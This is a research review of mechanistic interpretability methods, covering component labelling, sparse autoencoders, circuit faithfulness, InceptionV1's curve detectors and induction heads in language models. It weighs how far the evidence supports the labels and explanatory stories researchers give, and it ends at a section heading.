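# Classifying the Parts of Neural Networks and Telling Stories About Them: Methods, Evidence and Validity

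## Parts of a network, labels and explanatory stories

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computation inside it. A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the weights, so nobody writes down how the finished network solves a problem. Researchers have to work that out afterwards, and they usually start by naming parts. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace this practice to 1986, when Rumelhart and his co-authors published the backpropagation algorithm for training networks and described the rule that each unit and weight of their network had learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),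 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount how later researchers found edge detectors in image networks, and neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

Researchers sort the parts of a network into named classes and join the named parts into a story about how the network does something. The classes and the story can each look convincing before anyone has tested them.

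### The parts, in a network that closes quotation marks

Transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, process text as tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. For each token's position the network holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list begins as a code for the token alone. Every layer then computes something from it and adds the result back in:

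stream after a layer = stream before it + what the attention heads add + what the neurons add

An attention head copies information from some positions in the text to others. It multiplies a list of numbers from the current position (the query) by a list from each position up to and including the current one (the key). The larger the product for a position, the more of that position's content (the value) the head copies. Neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and adds the result to the stream through a second set of weights. The number a neuron produces on a given input is its activation, and the word also covers the lists of numbers that larger parts produce. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every possible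 next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to follow from end to end. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections to trace. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do this when every other part was frozen at its average value.

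Two neurons and one attention head do most of the computation that selects the closing quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron, which Gao and colleagues named the "quote detector", has a positive activation on an opening mark of either kind. Another, which they named the "quote type classifier", is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. The attention head, in a later layer, takes its key from the quote detector and its value from the type classifier, so it copies the quote type from the position of the opening mark. It writes this value to the residual stream at the final position, which raises the logit of the matching mark. The complete diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

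### Why researchers moved from neurons to features

In ordinary models, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Attention heads can be polysemantic too. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others. Each neuron then helps represent many properties. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with more neurons than they need.

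If superposition is right, the natural unit to label is the direction. Researchers call a direction a feature when they think it represents one property of the input or of the model's state. To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on how much of the dictionary is used. People or language models name the dictionary items afterwards.

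Rewriting a network's activations as combinations of dictionary features loses some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, run on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Interest in neurons has since partly revived. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentence openings such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are" rather than "is". About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and an equal number of sparse autoencoder features did no better. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring them after the network had mixed their activations together. The result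 shows that a few neurons can be enough to reproduce a behaviour, but not that each has a single meaning, so the choice of unit is still open. This report uses "component" for any part that someone labels, whether a neuron, a head, a feature or a group of these.

### Sorting and storytelling

A label is a short description of what a component responds to or does. A class is a set of components that share a label because they meet some criterion, stated or not. A story puts labelled components in order, gives each a role and explains how they produce a behaviour together. The components and connections it covers form a circuit. For example, a neuron might be labelled "quote detector", and a story about it might include the claim that a later head copies the quote type from the place the neuron marks.

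Each can be wrong, as Drori (2026) found in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He repeated the method of Gao and colleagues on models trained on simple English stories, using sentences that consist of "when", a name, an action and then "he" or "she". Sorting produced one component with negative activations on male names and another with negative activations on female names, both in the same attention head. The story was that the head carries the gender of the name forward and raises the logit of the right pronoun.

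The cut-down network behaves as the story describes, but its head spreads attention evenly over the whole sentence. This works because the two components are almost inactive on every word except the name. In the full model, the same head attends strongly from the last word to the name, a step missing from the story. On a related task, one component's label did not carry over to the full model, because the component was negative on female names in the cut-down network and positive on male names in the full one.

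### Three claims a label can make

A reader could take the label "quote detector" as a claim about the neuron's response (its activation is high on quotation marks and near zero elsewhere), its effect (altering the neuron changes how the model closes strings) or its role (in the model's computation, the neuron marks the place to copy from).

The usual evidence of what a component responds to is a set of top-activating examples, the inputs on which its activation is highest. A person or a language model looks for what these inputs have in common. Sharkey and colleagues caution that people tend to find the concepts they already have. They also note that annotators who labelled directions in the language model BERT assigned very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from, and that even arbitrary directions often yield a plausible description. A stricter test fixes the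 label first and then uses it to predict activations on new text.

A label that passes this test may still describe something the model never uses. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal. Some activations may predict whether a model will refuse a request only because a different property, in an earlier layer, drives both the activations and the refusal. Changing the activations would then have no effect on whether the model refuses.

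Researchers therefore have to intervene to learn about effects. Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of France is", inserts an activation from "the capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations, or amplifies it, to see how the output changes. Gao and colleagues linked one of their sparse models to an ordinary dense one and steered the quote type from double to single partway through a double-quoted string. The dense model's probability of producing a single quote rose steeply.

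These interventions have limitations. Patching between the France and Italy prompts detects only what differs between them, so it misses whatever makes the answer a city, which both prompts share. Ablation can also push a network into states that never occur in normal use.

A lot of published work is weakest where it infers a component's role from the effect of removing it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five language models on six tasks, including addition and Boolean logic, and selected the attention heads and neuron blocks that mattered most for each task. For most tasks, ablating the selected set did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, which would count as success in many papers. But ablating the set selected for a different task did almost as much damage. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy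 with one selection method and 5.4 with another. Damage from ablation therefore doesn't by itself show that a component is specific to the task. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their task, but hardly any neurons recurred from one example of the task to the next. Neurons present in at least half of the examples' circuits made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

Steering has the same limit. A direction that reliably makes a model refuse can be used to control refusal. But it may mix several concepts, and other directions may work equally well, so Joshi and colleagues don't accept it as proof that the model computes refusal with that direction.

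Evidence about a component's role has to concern its connections to other components. Path patching alters only the influence of one component on one other. Causal scrubbing swaps activations between inputs that the proposed story treats as equivalent; if the story is right, the behaviour should persist. Papers often claim a role without such tests. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary (words such as "encodes", or "the circuit" instead of "a circuit") more than the findings.

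### Questions to put to a class

By what test did the members get in? Without a membership criterion, "quote detector" covers whatever struck a researcher as quote-like. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, show what an explicit test can look like. They label single weights, a finer unit than most, but the logic carries over. A language model writes a short rule for when a weight matters. The researchers then remove the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, and measure

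recovery = 1 − (error with the weight kept only where the rule holds − normal error) / (error with the weight removed everywhere − normal error)

They repeat the measurement with the weight kept only where the rule does *not* hold. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, its negation recovers at most 25%, and it holds at no more than half of all positions. Without the last condition, a rule that is always true would pass.

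A label should be tested on material that did not suggest it, because pass rates can be much lower on new material. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, 12% of the sampled weights passed on the text that had suggested their rules, 5% passed on fresh text, and 0.4% passed reliably over ten further samples. For the sparse model of Gao and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 37%, 35% and 15%.

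We also need to know a class's coverage, meaning both the share of examined components that received the label and how much of each component's activity the label fits. We may learn little about a network from a few striking members among thousands of neurons, even if they are real. Coverage also includes known exceptions. When Gao and colleagues checked the parts of their string circuit on the full range of training text, some kept exactly one meaning and others did not.

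The class should also be stable. If it reflects how networks solve a problem, it should reappear when someone retrains the model, studies another model or uses another method. Li and Subramani compared the components that two standard methods selected for the same task. The overlap (shared components divided by all components in either set) was only 0.23, while the sets that a single method selected for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. At least in that comparison, the selected components depended more on the method than on the task.

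### Questions to put to a story

How much of the behaviour does the story cover? The common measure is faithfulness, how closely a circuit run alone matches the full model. Arora and colleagues take the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" and compute

faithfulness = (difference with the circuit alone − difference with everything ablated) / (difference in the full model − difference with everything ablated)

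A value of 1 means a perfect match. They also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, which should give a value close to 0. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically account for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

One test of a story is whether it predicts cases that were not used to make it. Another circuit studied by Gao and colleagues determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. In their account, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head compares this average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the account predicts that the model will fail on a long enough nested list. It did, as did dense models of similar ability.

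Drori's test had the opposite result. He extracted circuits using sentences about two people of opposite gender, where the last word had to be the pronoun for the person named first. When the two people had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the 77 circuits that had passed on the original sentences gave it almost no probability. This would be expected if those circuits simply output the pronoun of the gender opposite to the second name.

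A good fit is weak evidence for a story if other stories fit equally well, which is the problem of identifiability, or if the method would have produced a good fit regardless. Drori tested the method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 components with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 components for a similar result on the real pronoun task. One way to check a method is to apply it to a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism. Image networks with random weights are one example, and Drori notes that similar techniques had already found parts of them that performed well.

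## The catalogue of neurons in the image network InceptionV1

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI set out to examine every neuron in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network from Google that sorts photographs into categories, many of them dog breeds. The whole network has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that hosted the project. A group of people can inspect that many by hand, though it is a lot of work.

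InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations instead of a single number. Each activation depends only on a patch of the image. If a neuron's weighted total is negative, its activation is zero.

### Sorting 1,056 neurons into families

The catalogue covers the first five layers, which hold 1,056 neurons. The researchers looked at photographs that activated a neuron, an artificial image optimised to activate it strongly, and its connections to the layers before and after. They grouped neurons that seemed alike into families. Some families contain a dozen neurons that respond to the same pattern at different orientations or in different colours.

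| Layer | Some of its families |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters (an edge at one angle and position), colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | complex Gabor filters (an edge at one angle, whichever side is dark), colour contrast |
| conv2d2 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour, high-low frequency (fine detail on one side, coarse on the other) |
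| mixed3b | curves, spirals, object boundaries, parted fur, small heads |

Neurons near the input were the easiest to sort. According to *Distill*, Dynamically Typed's newsletter summary of the catalogue, the two families in the first layer together make up 85% of it. Line detectors make up about a quarter of the third layer. The fifth layer has more than a dozen families and many neurons that fit none of them. Some of these neurons seemed to be an early step toward detecting an animal's body part but also responded to much else.

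The researchers assigned neurons to families by judgement and described the families as ad hoc. They suspected that some families were real, but said many others were categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in. They studied a few neurons for months and others for a few minutes. They compared their work to Mendeleev arranging the elements on cards before anyone had a theory to explain the arrangement, and they left open whether their taxonomy was natural or merely useful to people.

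Automatic sorting also had problems. An existing method labelled each neuron with the human-annotated concept that best matched its activations, but for one neuron in mixed3b that concept was "cat", while Olah's team saw a detector of whiskers pointing left. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) automated a different task, finding the image properties that account for most of the variation in the activations of a group of neurons. They tried their method on the first two layers of InceptionV1.

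### The three claims of "Zoom In"

The essay that opened the project, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *Zoom In*, makes three general claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the fundamental unit. They correspond to directions in activation space, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
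3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

The essay calls these claims speculative and compares them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

The first claim concerns directions because some neurons are polysemantic. One neuron in a later layer responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations and can't be interpreted. The researchers attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition. They found a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels, and in the next layer the car signal was spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

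Olah and colleagues support their second claim with the most elaborate story in the essay, which describes a circuit for dog heads. Over several layers, one set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set responds to heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other. Later neurons add the two and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues inferred this from the weights between neurons they had already labelled. They also saw more direct pathways that bypass the left and right sets, and planned to test the story by editing the weights.

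They described their evidence for the third claim as anecdotal. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appeared in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and also in networks trained on photographs of places. A stricter comparison would have to rule out different features with closely correlated activations, such as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) explains that these neurons, unlike curve detectors, surprised the researchers. That makes them a useful case, because the researchers can't simply have been finding a familiar concept. Entezari and Bair (2019) had already found a similar class in AlexNet while investigating why some neurons in the visual cortex of macaques respond to blur. They showed the network simple shapes and found units that respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. The resemblance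 is encouraging, but similar descriptions don't establish that the units compute the same thing.

### The curve detectors

Ten curve detectors in mixed3b, fewer than 1% of the neurons in the catalogue, are by far the most closely studied. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, expected to spend a week on them but took months. They chose curves because curves are easy to draw and intermediate in complexity. Most researchers already accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for anything as complex as an ear or a face.

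Curve detectors are defined fairly tightly as neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. The definition excludes neurons that use curves to detect a circle or a spiral, as well as detectors of lines and corners. Cammarata and colleagues split the label into four claims. Curves themselves raise the activation, not something that often accompanies them (causality). The neurons respond to curves of many radii, colours and textures (generality). They have no meaningful second function (purity). Together they cover every orientation (family).

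**Feature visualisation.** The researchers start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase a neuron's activation. If a(x) is the activation on image x, they are looking for

x\* = the image x for which a(x) is largest

For these neurons, the procedure always produced a curve, even when the researchers rewarded it for producing varied images. This is evidence that curves cause the neurons to activate, since everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation. It is also evidence that no other pattern activates them equally strongly. But the procedure only shows what activates a neuron most, and a neuron might respond to something quite different at moderate levels.

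To examine the moderate levels of activation, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated neuron 3b:379. The photographs came in equal numbers from each band of activation. He sorted them into four groups: curves at the neuron's orientation, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The groups separated well. Strong activations went with good curves, and the most negative totals went with curves at opposing orientations.

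Strong activations are very rare, however. The neuron is active in 11% of cases, usually only slightly. Once the researchers took account of how often each level occurs, most of the images labelled as curves turned out to produce a weak activation or none. They blamed this partly on labelling errors, which matter a great deal when true curves are rare. They then weighted each level by its size as well as its frequency:

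contribution of a level = activation × probability of that activation

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's average output. The researchers suspected that labelling errors and noisy images explained the rest.

They supported this with attribution. A neuron's total is a sum, so each earlier neuron contributes its activation times its weight. For each photograph, the researchers generated an image showing these contributions. Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly show clocks, and the generated images indicated that the curves in those photographs were responsible. In many photographs that Cammarata had marked as having no curve, the generated image revealed a faint one. This second result is weaker than it looks because the generated image is itself a feature visualisation of earlier neurons, many of which detect lines and small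 curves, so it may tend to produce curves. A second person sorting the same photographs would have been a more independent check.

Photographs don't come with measured angles and radii, so the researchers drew curves and varied both. Simple drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changes of colour, brightness and filling made little difference, which is consistent with the claim that the neurons respond to curves in general. In the most telling test, activations rose steadily as the researchers rounded a sharp corner into an arc, whereas neurons that responded to any shape with the right orientation should have responded equally to both. Straight edges produced some response over a narrow range of orientations. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard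 deviations.

When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one neuron, its activation fell while that of the next neuron in the family rose. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of one pattern, but weaker evidence that they cover every orientation. The measurements with drawings showed two large gaps in coverage and some smaller ones, which the researchers explained partly by "double curve" neurons that respond at two orientations.

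A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector in mixed3a to a full one in mixed3b. Where the two have similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc, surrounded by weights that are near zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore becomes active when small pieces of curve line up along a larger curve. Where their orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. The pattern rotates with the orientation of the later neuron. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. The weights are the main evidence about the curve detectors' role. They show no second cause of activation, although Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose purpose they don't know.

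In a sequel, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of the algorithm. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-set neurons behaved approximately like the trained ones in InceptionV1. The account is therefore complete enough to build from, unlike most stories about networks. However, an approximate match on drawn curves doesn't rule out an extra function that the trained neurons perform only on photographs.

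How to classify a neuron sometimes remained unclear even after close study. Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, looks like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responds, puzzlingly, at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from the side. Cammarata and colleagues reclassified it as a detector of tilted circles and cited it as an example of how subjective such decisions can be.

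### Feature visualisations that mislead

Much of the catalogue rests on less evidence than the claims about curve detectors do. Cammarata and colleagues argued that feature visualisation and photographs together are usually enough to identify a neuron's main function, and that they had understood the basics of the curve family at first glance. The catalogue therefore depends a good deal on how reliable the optimised images from feature visualisation are.

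Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that anyone able to modify a network can make these images show whatever they like. Their first method exploits the fact that optimised images look nothing like photographs. Suppose one unit in InceptionV1's last layer responds to feathers and another to donuts. The researchers trained a small classifier whose output n is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image, and wired up a new unit that amounts to

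activation = max(0, feather − k(1 − n)) + max(0, donut − kn)

where k is a large constant. On a photograph the second term vanishes and the unit responds to feathers. During feature visualisation the first term vanishes and the resulting image shows a donut. The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method they gave all 512 units in one layer of another network almost the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

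Olah's team had studied an InceptionV1 that nobody had tampered with, so the researchers also tested an ordinary copy. In every layer, they compared the activations produced by the optimised image for a category, such as "cat", with those produced by real photographs of the same category. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same category and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different categories. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Until then, an optimised cat image produced activations about as similar to those for photographs of pizza as to those for photographs of cats.

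Geirhos and colleagues also make a more general mathematical argument. An optimised image approximates the input that activates a unit most. For any unit, another possible unit has the same maximum and minimum activation but behaves differently in between. They proved that, without further knowledge of the unit, no method of predicting its activations from these two extremes can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm.

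The evidence for the curve detectors holds up fairly well against this criticism. The comparison with photographs covered units in the last layer, far from mixed3b, and the theorem concerns what someone can infer from the extremes alone. Cammarata's photographs and the drawings supply information about the range in between. The criticism is more damaging for neurons that the team examined for only a few minutes, although the team looked at photographs and connections for these too, as well as optimised images. They also said that they used the optimised images much as programmers use variable names, without claiming that an image captures everything a neuron does.

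### The curve detectors that the catalogue missed

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) gave a better explanation of the gaps in orientation. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on all five layers of the catalogue. In mixed3b, he focused on the group of neurons with 5 × 5 grids, where earlier research had located the curve detectors. He then repeated the tests with drawn curves on dictionary features. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded at orientations that no neuron covered.

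The network had apparently represented these curves all along as combinations of neurons. One of the double curve neurons split mainly into two single curve features and a remaining double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the remaining double curve feature was an error of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features at once. As the penalty grew, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the single curve features rose. This fits the suspicion, but the penalty itself could also have forced the split, so it remains somewhat unclear which description is closer to how the network represents curves.

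Autoencoders also helped interpret neurons that Olah's team had been unable to classify, such as neuron 44 in conv2d1. Gorton's autoencoder separated it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A boundary detector in mixed3b that favoured fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. Gorton presents these as examples in a very early report and does not systematically count how many features are interpretable.

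Curve detectors thus still form a class, but the list of its members needed revision. The claim that the family covers all orientations was wrong for the ten neurons but seems closer to the truth for directions. This agrees with the first claim of *Zoom In*, that directions are the basic unit, and suggests that sorting by neuron missed some members of even the best-studied family.

### Pictures, metrics and the signal of structure

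Later in 2020, Leavitt and Morcos, two researchers at Facebook, objected to this style of work in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that the field relied on intuitions from attractive pictures and seldom tested them, and that an evocative image makes people feel they understand something whether or not it is faithful. For a neuron that responds to random static, for example, optimisation may produce a plain grey square. They also cited their own experiments, in which discouraging neurons from responding selectively to particular categories of object during training barely hurt a network's performance and sometimes improved it. If networks can do without such selectivity, we may learn little about how they work by finding selective neurons.

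Leavitt and Morcos use curves to illustrate a strong hypothesis. If the network needs curve-selective neurons, ablating them should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and ablating the more selective ones should reduce it more. If the network relies on curve directions spread across neurons, removing those directions should do more damage than removing single neurons. Either prediction could turn out to be false. The claim that curve-selective neurons exist is a much weaker hypothesis, because almost any large network might contain a few by chance.

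Olah had also asked for falsifiable claims. *Zoom In* argues that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights are changed. He later disagreed with critics about whether numbers have to come first. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) point out that the discovery of cells was qualitative and needed no error bars. They propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern in the observations too complex to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, so it must reflect something in the object. Their examples include the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors. They argue that such a pattern is convincing even if someone picked it out from hundreds of uninteresting ones.

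Olah and Jermyn are suspicious of metrics in a young field because a researcher can measure a quantity very carefully without knowing whether it tracks the property of interest. When their own team tried a new penalty for training sparse autoencoders, the summary statistics looked promising until somebody inspected the features. They concede that people also fool themselves very easily with qualitative work. Both papers warn about saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter to a decision. These maps can look highly structured because the original photograph is, and some hardly change when researchers replace the network's weights with random ones.

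The curve weights are fixed numbers inside the network, so their structure can't come from that of a particular photograph. The positive weights lie along an arc that rotates in step with the neuron's orientation, which is unlikely to happen by chance. This is good evidence that the connections are organised, but weaker evidence for the label, because reading the arc as a search for pieces of curve assumes that the earlier neurons detect such pieces. Olah and Jermyn accept that the interpretation is open to argument. A few striking grids of weights also don't show how much of the network is organised this way.

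Both sides could cite the 55% figure because it depends on which activations are considered important. Strong responses to curves almost disappear when activations are weighted by frequency alone, but curves make up a majority when activations are also weighted by size. The photographs that activated the neuron most strongly had looked like clean curves, and only counting revealed how much of its output came from images in which a person saw no curve. Measurement also revealed gaps in orientation that no single picture of a curve would have shown.

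The drawings tested the curve label, which would have been refuted if corners had activated the neurons as strongly as arcs. The charge of untested intuition does apply to what the neurons contribute to classification. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, but none involves removing them and measuring accuracy on round objects. A good version of that experiment would also have to remove the directions that Gorton found, because ablating the ten neurons alone would leave part of the curve representation intact. It would also need to measure accuracy on other kinds of object, because ablation often causes unspecific damage in language models.

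Even a clear drop in accuracy might have several explanations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that work based on interventions meets the demand for falsifiable hypotheses better than heat maps do. But they also find that several distinct features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which, if any, is the real cause.

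## Induction heads and the naming of attention heads

The best-known named part of a language model is the induction head, an attention head that helps the model repeat sequences from earlier in the same text. Researchers at Anthropic named it in 2021 and proposed a year later that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Researchers still use the name, but their account of what these heads do has changed a good deal, partly because they apply the name to different sets of heads.

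### How an induction head works

Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reads "Mrs Durs". The model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the next token should be "ley". If we call "urs" A and "ley" B, the text has the form A B ... A, and the model should continue with B. Two heads in different layers do this together:

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends one step back and copies the identity of A into the residual stream. That position now holds two pieces of information, "this is B" and "A came before".
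2. At the second A, the induction head forms its query from the current token. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at the position of B.
3. The induction head attends to B, copies it as its value and raises the logit of B.

The process needs two layers because a head's attention depends only on what the residual stream holds at the current position and at each earlier one. Until the first head acts, nothing at the position of B identifies the token before it. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, so the model doesn't need to have memorised the pair in training.

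Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2 that produces the same behaviour. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends to the token there.

### A mechanism, a behaviour or a score

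The original 2021 paper gave no exact definition of induction heads. Its researchers had found several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and they used the name for heads with these features. In very small models without neurons, they could also identify these heads from the weights alone. This was impractical in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

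They gave each head a score for both properties. For prefix matching, they generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times and computed

prefix-matching score = average attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats

To measure copying, they took the head's direct contribution to the logits, subtracted the mean and kept only the increases. The score is the share of the total increase that goes to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In ordinary text, a head might attend to a word simply because it would make a plausible continuation, which is why random tokens matter here.

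In small models without neurons, the two scores agreed well with measurements on the weights, so a head's behaviour was a reasonable guide to its mechanism. Nobody had made the same check in the large models. The scores form a continuum, although a group of heads clearly stands out at the top.

Later researchers mostly kept the prefix-matching score and dropped the copying score. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, took the top 1% or 3% of heads by prefix matching, and acknowledged that a true induction head would need mechanistic verification. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, took the top 2% of each model, and Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, took the top 2% of each layer, with a minimum of one head. These cutoffs fix the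 size of the class in advance, whether or not the model has that many induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more and a few reach 0.98, so a top-3% class mixes near-perfect examples with weak ones.

A ranking by prefix matching alone, without the copying score, can also include heads that aren't induction heads under the 2022 definition. Olsson and colleagues found a few such heads in their models with more than 16 layers. These heads scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores, meaning they attend to B but don't promote it.

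### The claim about in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text it has already read to predict what follows, without any change to its weights. Many researchers mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model has to solve another. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

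The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The score is negative if the extra text helps. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads, including some that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. Its evidence comes from a study of 34 models, ranging from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

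Their first argument is that induction heads formed at the same time as the score jumped. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the size of the score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never improved much. The researchers also looked at individual predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter*. After the jump, models were better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Induction heads would produce both changes. But the timing could also have a common cause. If models learn at this point to combine heads across layers, other useful mechanisms might appear along with induction heads.

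The second argument comes from an experiment on the architecture. The researchers let each head blend the key at position j with the key before it:

new key at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

where training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. A single head can now match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. Induction therefore seems to be enough to produce the jump, at least in models of one or two layers, the only sizes tested.

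The third argument, ablation, is the strongest. In small models without neurons, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the score, apparently because the damaged model became worse at ordinary prediction, so context could improve its predictions more. The researchers did not run ablations on the full-size models, which would have required much more computation.

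"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives examples from large models. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended from a word in a French or German sentence to the matching place in an earlier translation. Another was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depended on whether a month or a colour was paired with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also scored highly for prefix matching on random tokens, although the translation head's copying score was only 0.20. The paper's last two arguments are that the known mechanism could extend naturally to abstract matches, and that small and large models look alike on all the measurements.

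The researchers graded their own evidence, which few papers in the field do:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

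The bottom right grade looks generous. It depends mainly on the timing, which the researchers could observe at only about 15 points in each large model's training. The measure is also a problem, because after the jump the score was about 0.4 nats for both a tiny two-layer model and the largest one. Large models predicted better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. A measure that can't distinguish a two-layer model from one with 13 billion parameters probably misses much of what people mean by in-context learning.

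### Testing the steps

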